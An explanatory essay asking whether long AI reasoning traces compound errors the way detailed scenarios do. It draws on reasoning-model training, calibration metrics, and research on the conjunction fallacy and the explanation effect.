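# Do long AI reasoning traces compound errors the way detailed human scenarios do?

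## Reasoning traces, scenarios and the argument that links them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps are called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and can run from a few lines to many pages. People do something similar when they think about the future by constructing a scenario, which is a described sequence of events that leads to an outcome. Psychologists have known since the early 1980s that adding details to a scenario can make it more convincing even though they make it less likely to come true. A trace is also a chain of plausible statements, so its length might mislead in the same way.

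Here are a scenario and a trace. The scenario is an example from a 1983 paper on probability judgement by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, with two invented steps added in the middle. In their example, an earthquake in California causes a flood in which more than 1,000 people drown. The trace paraphrases the start of one that Bogdan, Macar and colleagues printed and analysed in *Thought Anchors* (2025). The question was how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has when written in base 2. Base 16 uses sixteen digits instead of ten.

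| Step | Scenario | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An earthquake strikes California. | Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits. |
| 2 | The shaking cracks a large dam. | The number has five base-16 digits. |
| 3 | The dam gives way before engineers can lower the water. | Five times four is 20. |
| 4 | The flood drowns more than 1,000 people. | So the number has 20 bits. |

Both columns move forward in small steps, and each step makes the next easier to accept. The answer on the right is wrong. Its first three lines are true, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which is three bits, not four, so the number has 19 bits.

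### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop repeats until the response is complete. Each new token therefore depends on all the earlier ones, including those the model produced. Once the model has produced the line about 20 bits, that line is part of the input for everything after it, just as the user's question is. Because of the randomness, the same question can produce different traces, and different answers, on different runs.

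Ordinary language models will also write out steps if a user gives them a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step". Developers train reasoning models to do this. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its own model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek began with a version named R1-Zero, using a template that required the model to reason first and then answer, each in its own marked part of the response. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a simple program rewarded each attempt equally for a correct final answer and for keeping to the format. The training procedure then subtracted the group's mean reward m from each attempt's reward r and divided by the group's standard deviation s, giving a score of (r − m)/s. It adjusted the model to make attempts with positive scores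 more likely and those with negative scores less likely. For example, if all 16 attempts keep to the format but only four are correct, those four score about +1.73 each and the other twelve about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from.

This reward does not constrain the reasoning itself. A trace in which two mistakes cancel out gets the same reward as a flawless one, and a correct answer gets the same reward whether or not the model expresses doubts about it. But a habit of checking increases the reward whenever it turns wrong answers into right ones. R1-Zero's traces grew steadily longer during training, although the reward did not depend directly on length, and they came to include more checks and more alternative approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent.

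R1-Zero's traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 itself DeepSeek added training on thousands of example conversations, along with further stages. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls this combination of worked examples and reinforcement learning (training by reward) the dominant recipe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar process much more briefly, saying that reinforcement learning teaches the company's reasoning models to produce a long internal chain of thought, try different strategies and recognize mistakes.

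Reasoning traces contain several kinds of sentence. Bogdan and colleagues sorted the sentences of 20 traces into eight categories by function. Calculation made up 32.7%, recalled facts and formulas 20.1%, and plans 15.5%. Another 14.0% expressed doubt or changed approach. Most of the rest were checks and summaries of intermediate results, and only 0.7% stated the final answer. The traces averaged 144 sentences and came from a fairly small model working on ten hard mathematics problems, so the shares would surely differ for a question about history. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) still uses the same eight categories.

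The trace about 66666 contains nearly all of them. After the line about 20 bits, the model wrote that it should check whether a leading zero affected the count. It converted the number to decimal and got 419,430, which lies between 2^18 (262,144) and 2^19 (524,288) and so needs 19 bits. It noted that the two results disagreed, redid the conversion, got the same figure, and suggested that leading zeros explained the difference. People writing scenarios rarely stop partway through to reconsider an earlier event, such as whether a dam failed.

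A trace is also not a complete record of what happens inside a model. Hu and colleagues' list of known failures of reasoning models includes cases where the internal computation differs from the written steps. So when a false answer follows a false line in a trace, that line may not have caused it.

### Joint probability and calibration

The joint probability of several claims is the probability that all of them are true. For two events it is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first:

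P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

In an example with invented numbers, the chance of a major California earthquake next year is 10%, and if it happens, the chance of a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people is 5%. The chance of both is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. Without an earthquake, the chance of such a flood, from a hurricane for instance, is 2%, which adds 0.90 × 0.02, or 1.8%. The chance of such a flood from any cause is therefore 2.3%, so the scenario with both an earthquake and a flood is less than a quarter as likely as a flood from any cause.

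Whatever the numbers, the joint probability of a story's parts can never exceed the probability of any one part, because whenever the whole story comes true, each part does too. People often judge otherwise, an error called the conjunction fallacy. How much a detail lowers the probability of the whole depends on how likely the detail is given the rest of the story. A detail that is 99% certain barely lowers it, while one with a 50% chance halves it.

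Researchers usually test whether a model is overconfident by asking it how likely its answers are to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), for example, has models answer four-choice questions and give a probability, from 0 to 100, that each answer is right. *CALIBER* (2026) defines such probabilities as calibrated if answers given with confidence p are right with probability p, so four in five of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy.

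Two measures summarize how far stated confidence is from actual results. For the expected calibration error, answers are grouped into bins by stated confidence. The error is the average absolute gap between a bin's average confidence and its accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's stated confidence and its outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both. In the made-up table below, three models each answer ten questions and get five right.

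| Model | Stated confidence | Average confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on five answers (three right), 60% on five (two right) | 75% | 0.25 | 0.305 |
| B | 50% on all ten (five right) | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 80% on five (four right), 20% on five (one right) | 50% | 0 | 0.16 |

Model A is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Only 60% of the answers in its 90% bin are right, and only 40% of those in its 60% bin. The bins are equally large, so the gaps of 0.30 and 0.20 average to a calibration error of 0.25. Model B has a calibration error of zero but is of little use, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about this case. Model C is as well calibrated as Model B and also separates its good answers from its bad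 ones, but of the two measures only the Brier score reflects this difference.

The calibration error also depends on where one draws the bins, as *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes. The Brier score needs no bins, and in expectation it is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. But it reflects the difficulty of the questions as well as calibration. Someone who guesses at random on four-choice questions and always states 25% can expect a score of 0.1875, which is better than model B's, although the guesser is right half as often as model B. Brier scores are therefore best compared on the same questions.

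### The argument

With these terms in place, the analogy between traces and scenarios becomes an argument with four premises.

1. Each added step is a further claim that may be false, so the joint probability of the steps falls as the trace grows.
2. An error, once it is in the trace, stays there and spoils what follows.
3. Longer traces are therefore less often right.
4. Each plausible step nevertheless raises confidence in the answer.

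The argument's conclusion is that long reasoning produces answers that come with more confidence but are less likely to be correct. In its most pessimistic version, every step has the same independent chance of error and no errors are corrected, so the probability of a correct answer falls exponentially with the number of steps.

Each premise can fail even if the others hold. The probability that every step is correct falls as steps are added, by simple arithmetic, but the user of a model mostly wants the final answer to be right. In the trace about 66666, the model wrote down a false answer but still ended with a true one, so errors do not have to persist. How often they persist is an empirical question, and one tidy example does not show the answer.

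Even if models repaired every repairable mistake, long traces might still end in wrong answers more often than short ones, because hard questions call for more steps. This would be a selection effect, in which average accuracy changes because of which problems are in the sample, and the extra reasoning would not make any single answer worse. Confidence also need not rise with every step, since a step that exposes a conflict, such as 19 bits against 20, is a good reason to become less sure.

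The relative change in accuracy and confidence also matters. Suppose a longer trace raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 70% and its average confidence from 65% to 90%. The answers now have more warrant than before, so the argument's conclusion is false as it stands. But overconfidence has grown from 5 points to 20, so anyone who trusts the model's confidence figures is more misled about how reliable its answers are. A weaker version of the worry about long reasoning can therefore be right even if longer traces are more accurate. If accuracy and confidence fell together, the answers would be worse, but nobody would have been misled about their reliability.

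The premise about confidence is still ambiguous, because it could mean the model's confidence or the reader's. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* divides a response into a trace, an answer and a stated confidence, which the model generates from the question, the trace and the answer. The stated confidence is therefore more generated text, and the contents of the trace can raise or lower it. The reader's confidence is a person's belief, and that person may have studied the whole trace, skimmed it or seen only the answer. The two can differ, for example when a model states 55% confidence after a trace that leaves its reader certain.

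The distinction is easy to miss with scenarios, because the person who writes one often comes to believe it. A reasoning trace is written by a model, and the person who comes to believe it is a reader. Experiments that ask models for probabilities are therefore evidence only about the probabilities models give. Evidence about readers comes from experiments that show people explanations.

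## Why an added detail can make a story seem more likely

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people follow the conjunction rule, that "A and B" can never be more probable than A. They gave dozens of problems, including the earthquake-and-flood scenario, to more than 3,000 people. On many of the problems, most people broke the rule.

### The Linda problem

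Their best-known problem is about an imaginary woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and she joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants read this sketch and ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. Three of the statements were that she is a bank teller, that she is active in the feminist movement, and that she is both.

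Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so a person cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. But 89% of 88 undergraduates ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable. Training in statistics made almost no difference, as 90% of 53 graduate students who had taken at least one course did the same, as did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced ones.

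Tversky and Kahneman call this a direct test, because each participant saw both statements. They also ran an indirect test, in which one group's list contained the combined statement and another group's list contained the two separate ones, so nobody could compare them. Undergraduates in the indirect test gave the combined statement an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" an average of 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. The averages in the direct test were the same. Tversky and Kahneman had expected people who saw both statements to notice the overlap and correct themselves, and were surprised that so few did.

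They then tried to make the overlap impossible to miss. The participants in the table are undergraduates, except in the last row.

| Task | People | Share who favoured "both" over "bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the more probable of the two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" as the shorter statement | 75 | 57% |
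| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 (graduate students with several statistics courses) | 64 | 36% |

Tversky and Kahneman think people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. People find it hard to work out the probability that Linda is a bank teller, but they can see at once how well she fits their picture of one, a kind of fit Tversky and Kahneman call representativeness. When 88 other undergraduates ranked the statements by how much Linda resembled a typical member of each group, 85% put the feminist first, the feminist bank teller next and the bank teller last. The average ranks for resemblance and probability had a correlation of 0.98.

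The conjunction rule does not apply to resemblance. Adding "feminist" to "bank teller" makes the description fit Linda better, even though fewer women are both. The effect depends on the personality sketch. When Tversky and Kahneman removed it and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

Expertise in the subject did not prevent the error either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians short case descriptions, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank the patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such a patient, and shortness of breath is typical. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

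### Details that supply a cause

Linda's feminism fits her description but has no particular connection with working in a bank. In other problems, the added detail explains the event. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% of them thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. In another version, the combined statement was that Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated man, Mr G., was over 55. Each fact was as likely as before, but the error rate halved, to 29% of 90 students.

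So the link between age and heart attacks had caused much of the error. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when people read about a cause and its effect, they automatically judge how strongly the cause would produce the effect. This impression then raises their estimate for the pair, even though the pair also requires the cause to happen. Adding a motive can raise estimates in the same way. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the conclusions the police might reach by likelihood. When one possible conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the conclusion that he was a drug addict. When that conclusion added that he killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% ranked it above the drug addict conclusion.

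The studies of scenarios used the indirect method. In April 1982, 245 students at the University of British Columbia estimated the probability of several events in 1983. Those who read only about a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people in North America gave it an average of 2.2%. Those who read that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood gave 3.1%. (These are geometric means, which stop a few very high guesses from dominating the average.)

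Three months later Tversky and Kahneman repeated the exercise with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high, although the second prediction required more to happen.

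In a third pair of predictions, participants rated a 30% fall in American oil consumption 0.22% likely on its own and 0.36% likely together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman guessed that this gap was smaller because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise.

### Whether people misread the question

Many critics accept these results but deny that they show an error. They argue that the participants understood the question as people would in everyday language, and answered it sensibly on that reading.

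One dispute is over the word "probable", which can also mean plausible or believable. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that listeners expect a speaker's information to be relevant. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the sketch of Linda is irrelevant, because she cannot be more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. A participant who assumes that the sketch is there for a reason will therefore look for another meaning. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to do the Linda problem and then explain the word (in German, *wahrscheinlich*) to an imaginary non-native speaker. Fifteen of the 18 broke the conjunction rule, and only 7 of the group's 39 paraphrases were mathematical. The most common paraphrase was "possibility".

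They also gave the sketch a different purpose by having students rate how typical Linda was of each group before judging probability. This lowered the error rate from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud as they worked.

Asking about numbers of people reduces the error even more. *The dependence of the conjunction fallacy on subtle linguistic factors* (Fiedler, 1988) compared probability and frequency questions on seven problems and found an average error rate of 73% for probabilities and 23% for frequencies. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of 20 students broke the rule in one study, and 3 of 23 did in another.

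Tversky and Kahneman attribute this improvement to the stated number of people, which helps participants picture one group inside another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think the word "frequency" matters more, because it has a narrower meaning than "probability". When they left out the number 200 but still asked for frequencies, 16% of students made the error. When they kept the 200 women but asked for the probability that one of them, drawn at random, was a bank teller, 67% did. They also note that people make fewer errors when estimating numbers than when ranking statements, which accounts for part of the improvement. One study they review, by Jones, Jones and Frisch (1995), found little improvement, with error rates of 85% for probabilities and 81% for frequencies.

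Researchers can avoid the word "probable" by offering a bet, since people who want to win should choose the likelier event. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if the colour sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and is therefore less likely to appear. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that some players may have thought only the number of each colour mattered. The longer sequence would then be the better bet, because the chance of two greens and four reds in six rolls is 8.2%, compared with 4.1% for one green and four reds in five rolls.

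In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (2002), Sides, Osherson and colleagues later reduced the room for confusion by using statements that were clearly conjunctions. People made the error as often when betting as when judging probabilities.

Another objection is that people may misread the shorter statement. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which it is reasonable to think less likely. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the physicians in their study about this, and 60 said they had taken a symptom on the list to be one of several the patient might have. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy*, addressed the objection more directly by offering "A and not B" as a separate option, so that participants had no reason to read "A" as "A and not B". The review chapter *What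 Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* reports that the error became less common with this method but remained prevalent.

Researchers also dispute how people read "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" goes to people in either group, not only to people in both. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, therefore reminded bettors that both events had to happen for them to win, and still found frequent errors. Tentori and Crupi (2012) later ran two further experiments using their critics' method of checking how people read "and", and the results contradicted the critics' findings.

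The review chapter concludes that misreadings inflated the original error rates somewhat but do not fully explain the effect, and that the error can still affect more than half of judgements when the wording is careful and the scenario suitable. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but error rates also depend on the setting. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports a significantly lower error rate for the Linda problem when participants had a mild incentive. The rate fell sharply when they could consult one another, particularly when group size increased from two to three.

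### Which details have the largest effect

The forecasters may have judged the chance of a suspension if there were an invasion, rather than the joint probability of an invasion and a suspension. That conditional probability can easily be higher than the chance of a suspension by itself, so a higher estimate would not be an error.

Tversky and Kahneman tested this idea with the health survey. Among people who had made the error, the average estimate for men who were both over 55 and had had a heart attack was 45%. Another group estimated the conditional probability, the share of men over 55 who had had a heart attack, at 59% on average. So not everyone who made the error was reporting the conditional probability, although some may have been. The forecasters' estimates are also hard to explain this way, because an average of 0.47% would be strangely low for a break in relations after a Russian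 invasion of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman propose instead that the conditional probability acts as an anchor, a starting figure that pulls up the estimate for both things together.

How often people make the error depends heavily on how likely each part of the statement is. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) cites a 1996 study by Fisk and Pidgeon in which up to 85% of people made the error when an unlikely event was combined with a likely one, but as few as 10% did when both events were unlikely. The Linda problem combines an unlikely job with a likely political commitment, which is close to ideal for producing the error.

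Costello and Watts also describe evidence that representativeness is not the whole explanation. In experiments from 1991, Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen asked participants about the eyes and hair of aliens on imaginary planets. Participants had no picture of a typical alien, but they made the error just as often as on problems like Linda's. They also made it when half of the statement was about Linda and half about someone else, so that no one person could fit the whole description.

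The error rates of 10% are too low to fit a simple alternative explanation, that people average the two probabilities when they should multiply them. If people think there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 95% chance that she is a feminist, any average of the two is above 5%. Averaging would therefore produce the error for almost every pair of events, and even with random variation in people's answers, the error should appear at least half the time.

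Costello and Watts suggest that the reasoning is sound but noisy. In their model, people estimate a probability by recalling cases and counting those that match, and they misread each case with some small probability d. For an event with true probability P, the average estimate is then

(1 − 2d) × P + d

With d at 10%, a true probability of 5% produces an average estimate of 14%, and a true probability of 4.75% produces 13.8%. These averages are so close that random variation will often give the less probable event the higher estimate. This happens most often when the added detail is nearly certain. The original model could not produce error rates above 50%, so Costello and Watts extended it to account for higher rates.

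In *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008) propose that the effect depends on how much the evidence supports the added detail, not on how probable the detail is. Evidence supports, or "confirms", a claim in their sense if it makes the claim more probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of people give music lessons but 40% of people with a violin degree do, while 90% of both groups own an umbrella. Learning that someone has a violin degree multiplies the odds that they give lessons by 66, from 1 to 99 up to 2 to 3. It does not change the odds that they own an umbrella, although owning an umbrella is still more probable than giving lessons.

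Tentori, Crupi and Russo used this example in a 2013 experiment, which the review chapter describes. Participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance and chose the most probable of three statements: that O. is an expert mountaineer, that O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or that O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. Among those who wrongly chose a longer statement, 83% picked the music lessons and 17% the umbrella. This result counts against explanations based on averaging or random noise, which predict more errors with the more probable detail, the umbrella. It also makes the idea of representativeness more precise, since a detail that the evidence strongly supports seems to fit.

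In *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023) asked 80 students and staff to judge probabilities in five problems and to rate how strongly the evidence supported each added detail. But people who saw stronger support did not make the error significantly more often, as this account would lead one to expect. The two studies don't quite conflict, because every added detail in the 2023 study had at least some support, while the 2013 study compared a supported detail with an unsupported one. Support may matter even if stronger support doesn't lead to more errors.

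### "Burdensome Details" and forecasts about technology

The best-known application of these findings to technology is Yudkowsky's (2007) LessWrong essay *Burdensome Details*. It suggests that futurists can get people to believe a long, specific story about the future because each detail makes the rest sound better. His example is a forecast in which China refuses to obey an international agreement on nanotechnology, an arms race follows, and the world slides into war. Yudkowsky wants readers to ask how anyone could know each detail, starting with why the country is China. He had already discussed the conjunction fallacy in a chapter on biases in judging global risks. *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (Loosemore, 2006), a critical reply on a mailing list, quoted a section of that chapter.

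Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one of the two predictions, so they could not have avoided their error by comparing them. Yudkowsky therefore advises treating the word "and" as a warning and lowering the probability substantially whenever it appears, in their case by a factor of at least four. He also suggests adding up improbabilities in bits, where each bit halves the probability. If one claim has 1 bit of improbability (a probability of 1/2) and another has 4 bits (1/16), together they have 5 bits (1/32).

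As with any joint probability, the second figure has to be estimated on the assumption that the first claim is true, so a fixed penalty for every "and" would make a coherent forecast look too unlikely. One reader of the essay also objected that detailed scenarios usually mean "something like this will happen" and that their authors do not expect every detail to come true. If so, the forecast to judge is the broader one that the story illustrates. Yudkowsky's warning still applies to readers who take the illustration literally. But he offers no data on forecasts about technology, so this part of the essay extrapolates from the experiments.

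Another reader, Nick Tarleton, raised a more serious difficulty. The forecasters who read only about a break in relations might not have thought of an invasion of Poland, but would have found it fairly likely if they had. Those who read the longer version, which mentioned the invasion, could then reasonably give a higher estimate. In that case, the first group overlooked a possibility, but no forecaster held two contradictory beliefs.

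A third reader made a similar point with very large numbers, and it works just as well with small ones. Someone who reads that 8,051 is not a prime number may reasonably be unsure. If the statement adds that 83 divides 8,051, it claims more, but the reader can now do the division, get 97, and be certain.

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) develop this into a general theory in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*. They argue that people in everyday life expect to learn from what they hear, while the conjunction rule assumes that everyone has the same fixed information. The effect became smaller when the researchers reworded some of the classic problems so that there was nothing to learn, and also when participants could first learn about the mechanism behind a scenario.

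The conjunction rule still applies to one person's beliefs at any one moment, so Maguire and colleagues go too far in saying that it does not hold in such cases. But their objection is sound for indirect tests, where the two groups read different things. It fits well with the smaller effect in the oil problem, where readers of the short version probably thought of a price rise anyway. It is less convincing for Poland. The country had been under martial law since December 1981, so professional analysts had probably already considered a Russian invasion, although reading about one may have reminded them of the possibility.

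Direct tests largely avoid this problem because each participant reads both statements before judging, but they are more open to the objection that people misread the shorter statement. Neither objection explains all the evidence, and people tend to favour the more detailed story under both methods.

### What the participants compared

In each of these experiments, people judge two descriptions, one a more specific version of the other. The result is a ranking or a gap between two estimates, so researchers do not need to know the true probability, which helps with one-off events such as a diplomatic crisis. But they also cannot tell how accurate anyone was. In the Polish case, the forecasters may have overestimated the probability of the long version, underestimated that of the short one, or both.

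The experimenters also chose the details. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they warned that the error rates are not an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. The longer description usually adds only one detail, and participants just read it and give a judgement. They do not have to think of the detail themselves, and they cannot drop it if they come to doubt it. Research on the explanation effect instead studies people who imagine or explain an outcome for themselves. Researchers have also given the Linda problem to language models, but there too the model judges descriptions that someone else has written.

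## How building or reading an explanation raises people's confidence

Forecasters who write scenarios and models that write reasoning traces have to build the case first, unlike the people who ranked statements about Linda. Psychologists have studied this by assigning people an outcome, having them imagine or explain how it could happen, and then asking how likely it is. People's estimates usually go up, even though they know the outcome is hypothetical. Psychologists call this rise the explanation effect.

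*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) traces the first demonstration of this effect to a 1977 study by Ross, Lepper and colleagues. Participants read a psychiatric patient's case history, then explained why the patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Afterwards, they thought the patient was more likely to do what they had explained.

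Imagining an outcome can raise people's confidence in it even if they don't explain it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a reward for a successful season, but their predictions of the team's record were no different. In both experiments, some students also explained the event they had imagined, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it.

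*Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, 1982) extended the finding to events in people's own lives and to their behaviour. In one experiment, some homeowners heard about the advantages of cable television, while others imagined themselves enjoying those advantages. About 47% of those who imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard the description. However, the experiment measured subscriptions rather than probability judgements, and imagining cable television may simply have made it more attractive.

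### Different conclusions from the same evidence

Hirt and Markman's own experiments show how much an explanation can change the judgements of people who all have the same information. In one experiment, 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, and saw four answers from each on a test of preference for risky or cautious actions. Each firefighter had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the material showed no connection between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why risk-taking might make no difference. A control group did mathematics problems instead. Everyone then estimated the correlation between risk-taking and success, from −1 to 1, and rated their confidence in their judgement of the relationship.

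| What the students explained | Average estimated correlation | Average confidence (1 to 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 0.32 | 7.6 |
| Risk-takers are worse firefighters | −0.17 | 7.4 |
| Risk-taking makes no difference | 0.29 | 8.0 |
| Risk-takers are better firefighters | 0.65 | 8.3 |

The differences in confidence are small enough to be chance. Explaining had pushed the estimates far apart, but students were about equally sure of their judgements whichever way it had pushed them. (Other students in this experiment explained two of the relationships, and their estimates stayed close to the control group's.)

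In another of the experiments, in May and June 1993, 115 baseball fans read scouting reports on the seven teams in one division of the National League. The control group gave the Montreal Expos an average 46% chance of finishing first. Fans who first explained how the Expos could have won gave them 69%. They were also more confident in their predictions about the team, averaging 9.5 out of 13 compared with 8.1. Among the fans who explained an Expos win, those who knew more about baseball tended to give lower estimates.

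The Philadelphia Phillies won the division. One season cannot show how well calibrated anyone was, but the comparison between the groups does not depend on the result. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random and gave them the same reports, so the extra 23 points came from the exercise and not from baseball news.

### Koehler's account

The most influential account of the effect is Koehler's (1991) review of such studies, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*. Koehler argues that people who explain or imagine an outcome temporarily assume that it is true, then assess how plausibly it accounts for the evidence. This assumption changes how they represent the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what information they look for.

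The firefighter task can illustrate each change. A student who has to explain why risk-takers do better thinks about why risk-taking helps and no longer asks whether it matters. The successful firefighter's two risky answers now look important, and the two cautious ones look like exceptions. Once the student has thought of a good explanation, such as the nerve it takes to enter a burning building, they have little reason to consider firefighters whose risks ended badly. After the exercise ends, the impression of a good fit remains and makes the link between risk-taking and success seem likely.

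An outcome can fit the evidence well and still be unlikely. In a made-up example, 70 baseball teams play in ten divisions of seven, so ten teams will finish first. Eight of those ten champions (80%) have strong pitching, but so do 24 of the other 60 teams. Only 8 of the 32 teams with strong pitching, or 25%, finish first. Someone who assumes that a team has won and asks whether its pitching fits will find that it does, and may never think about the 24 teams with strong pitching that didn't finish first.

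On this account, any task that makes people treat an outcome as true should raise their confidence in it, whether or not they write an argument. That agrees with Carroll's finding that explaining an imagined outcome did not raise confidence further. Carroll instead interpreted the effect using the availability heuristic: people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind more easily, and imagining it once makes it easier to imagine again.

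A third experiment by Hirt and Markman helps separate the two ideas. They gave 548 students detailed information about two fictional high school football teams, Norwood and Medway, and had most of them explain a narrow or convincing win by one team. The students' predictions leaned towards the team whose win they had explained, and so did the facts they later remembered.

Some of the students then explained a second win by the same team with a different margin, such as a narrow Medway win after a convincing one. Of the facts they recalled that favoured one team, 69% still favoured Medway, compared with 62% in the control group. But their predictions no longer differed significantly from the control group's. If people judged only by the arguments they could remember, these students should still have favoured Medway. Koehler's account fits better, because it is hard to keep treating one result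 as a fact while explaining a different one.

The experiment also provides some evidence against the idea that confidence grows with the length of a case. Students who explained two Medway wins favoured Medway less than those who explained one convincing win, even though they had built more of a case for Medway.

### Reading a possible answer

Seeing a possible outcome can lead people to overestimate its likelihood even when no one asks them to imagine it. In *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork showed 30 Hebrew-speaking students 45 pairs of words. For each pair, the students estimated how many people out of 100 would reply to the first word with the second if asked to say whatever word came to mind immediately. Their estimates averaged 49.6%, while the actual figures from earlier word-association surveys averaged 9.4%. For pairs where only about 4% of people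 gave the second word, the average estimate was around 62%.

The researchers think that seeing a response draws attention to the aspects of the first word that fit it. For example, "bank" paired with "river" brings to mind the side of a river, while "bank" paired with "loan" brings to mind a financial institution. Each response then seems natural, and neither makes the other seem less likely, although a person can give only one first response.

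Word association is very different from forecasting or mathematics, and the size of the error probably depends on the task. But the students were not unusually gullible. Their estimates rose with the true figures, and averaged about 8% when nobody in the surveys had given the second word. Their errors came when the words had some connection, because even a weak one looked strong once they had seen both words. Someone who reads a model's answer before thinking about the question is in a similar position.

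### Reasons against an answer

If explaining an outcome makes people neglect the alternatives, having them consider the alternatives should help. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) is the classic test of this idea. Participants answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that their choice was right.

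In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way. They then answered ten more, but before choosing each answer they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option. Their average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7%, and the share of right answers rose from 62.9% to 66.9%. Overconfidence, the gap between the two, fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. The fall in confidence was statistically significant, but the rise in accuracy was not.

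The second experiment tested which reasons had helped. Another 200 people answered 30 questions normally and 30 more in which they also wrote one or two reasons after choosing an answer. The calibration error in the table averages the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, not the absolute ones.

| Reasons written | Overconfidence without and with the task | Calibration error without and with the task |
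|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| One against it | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

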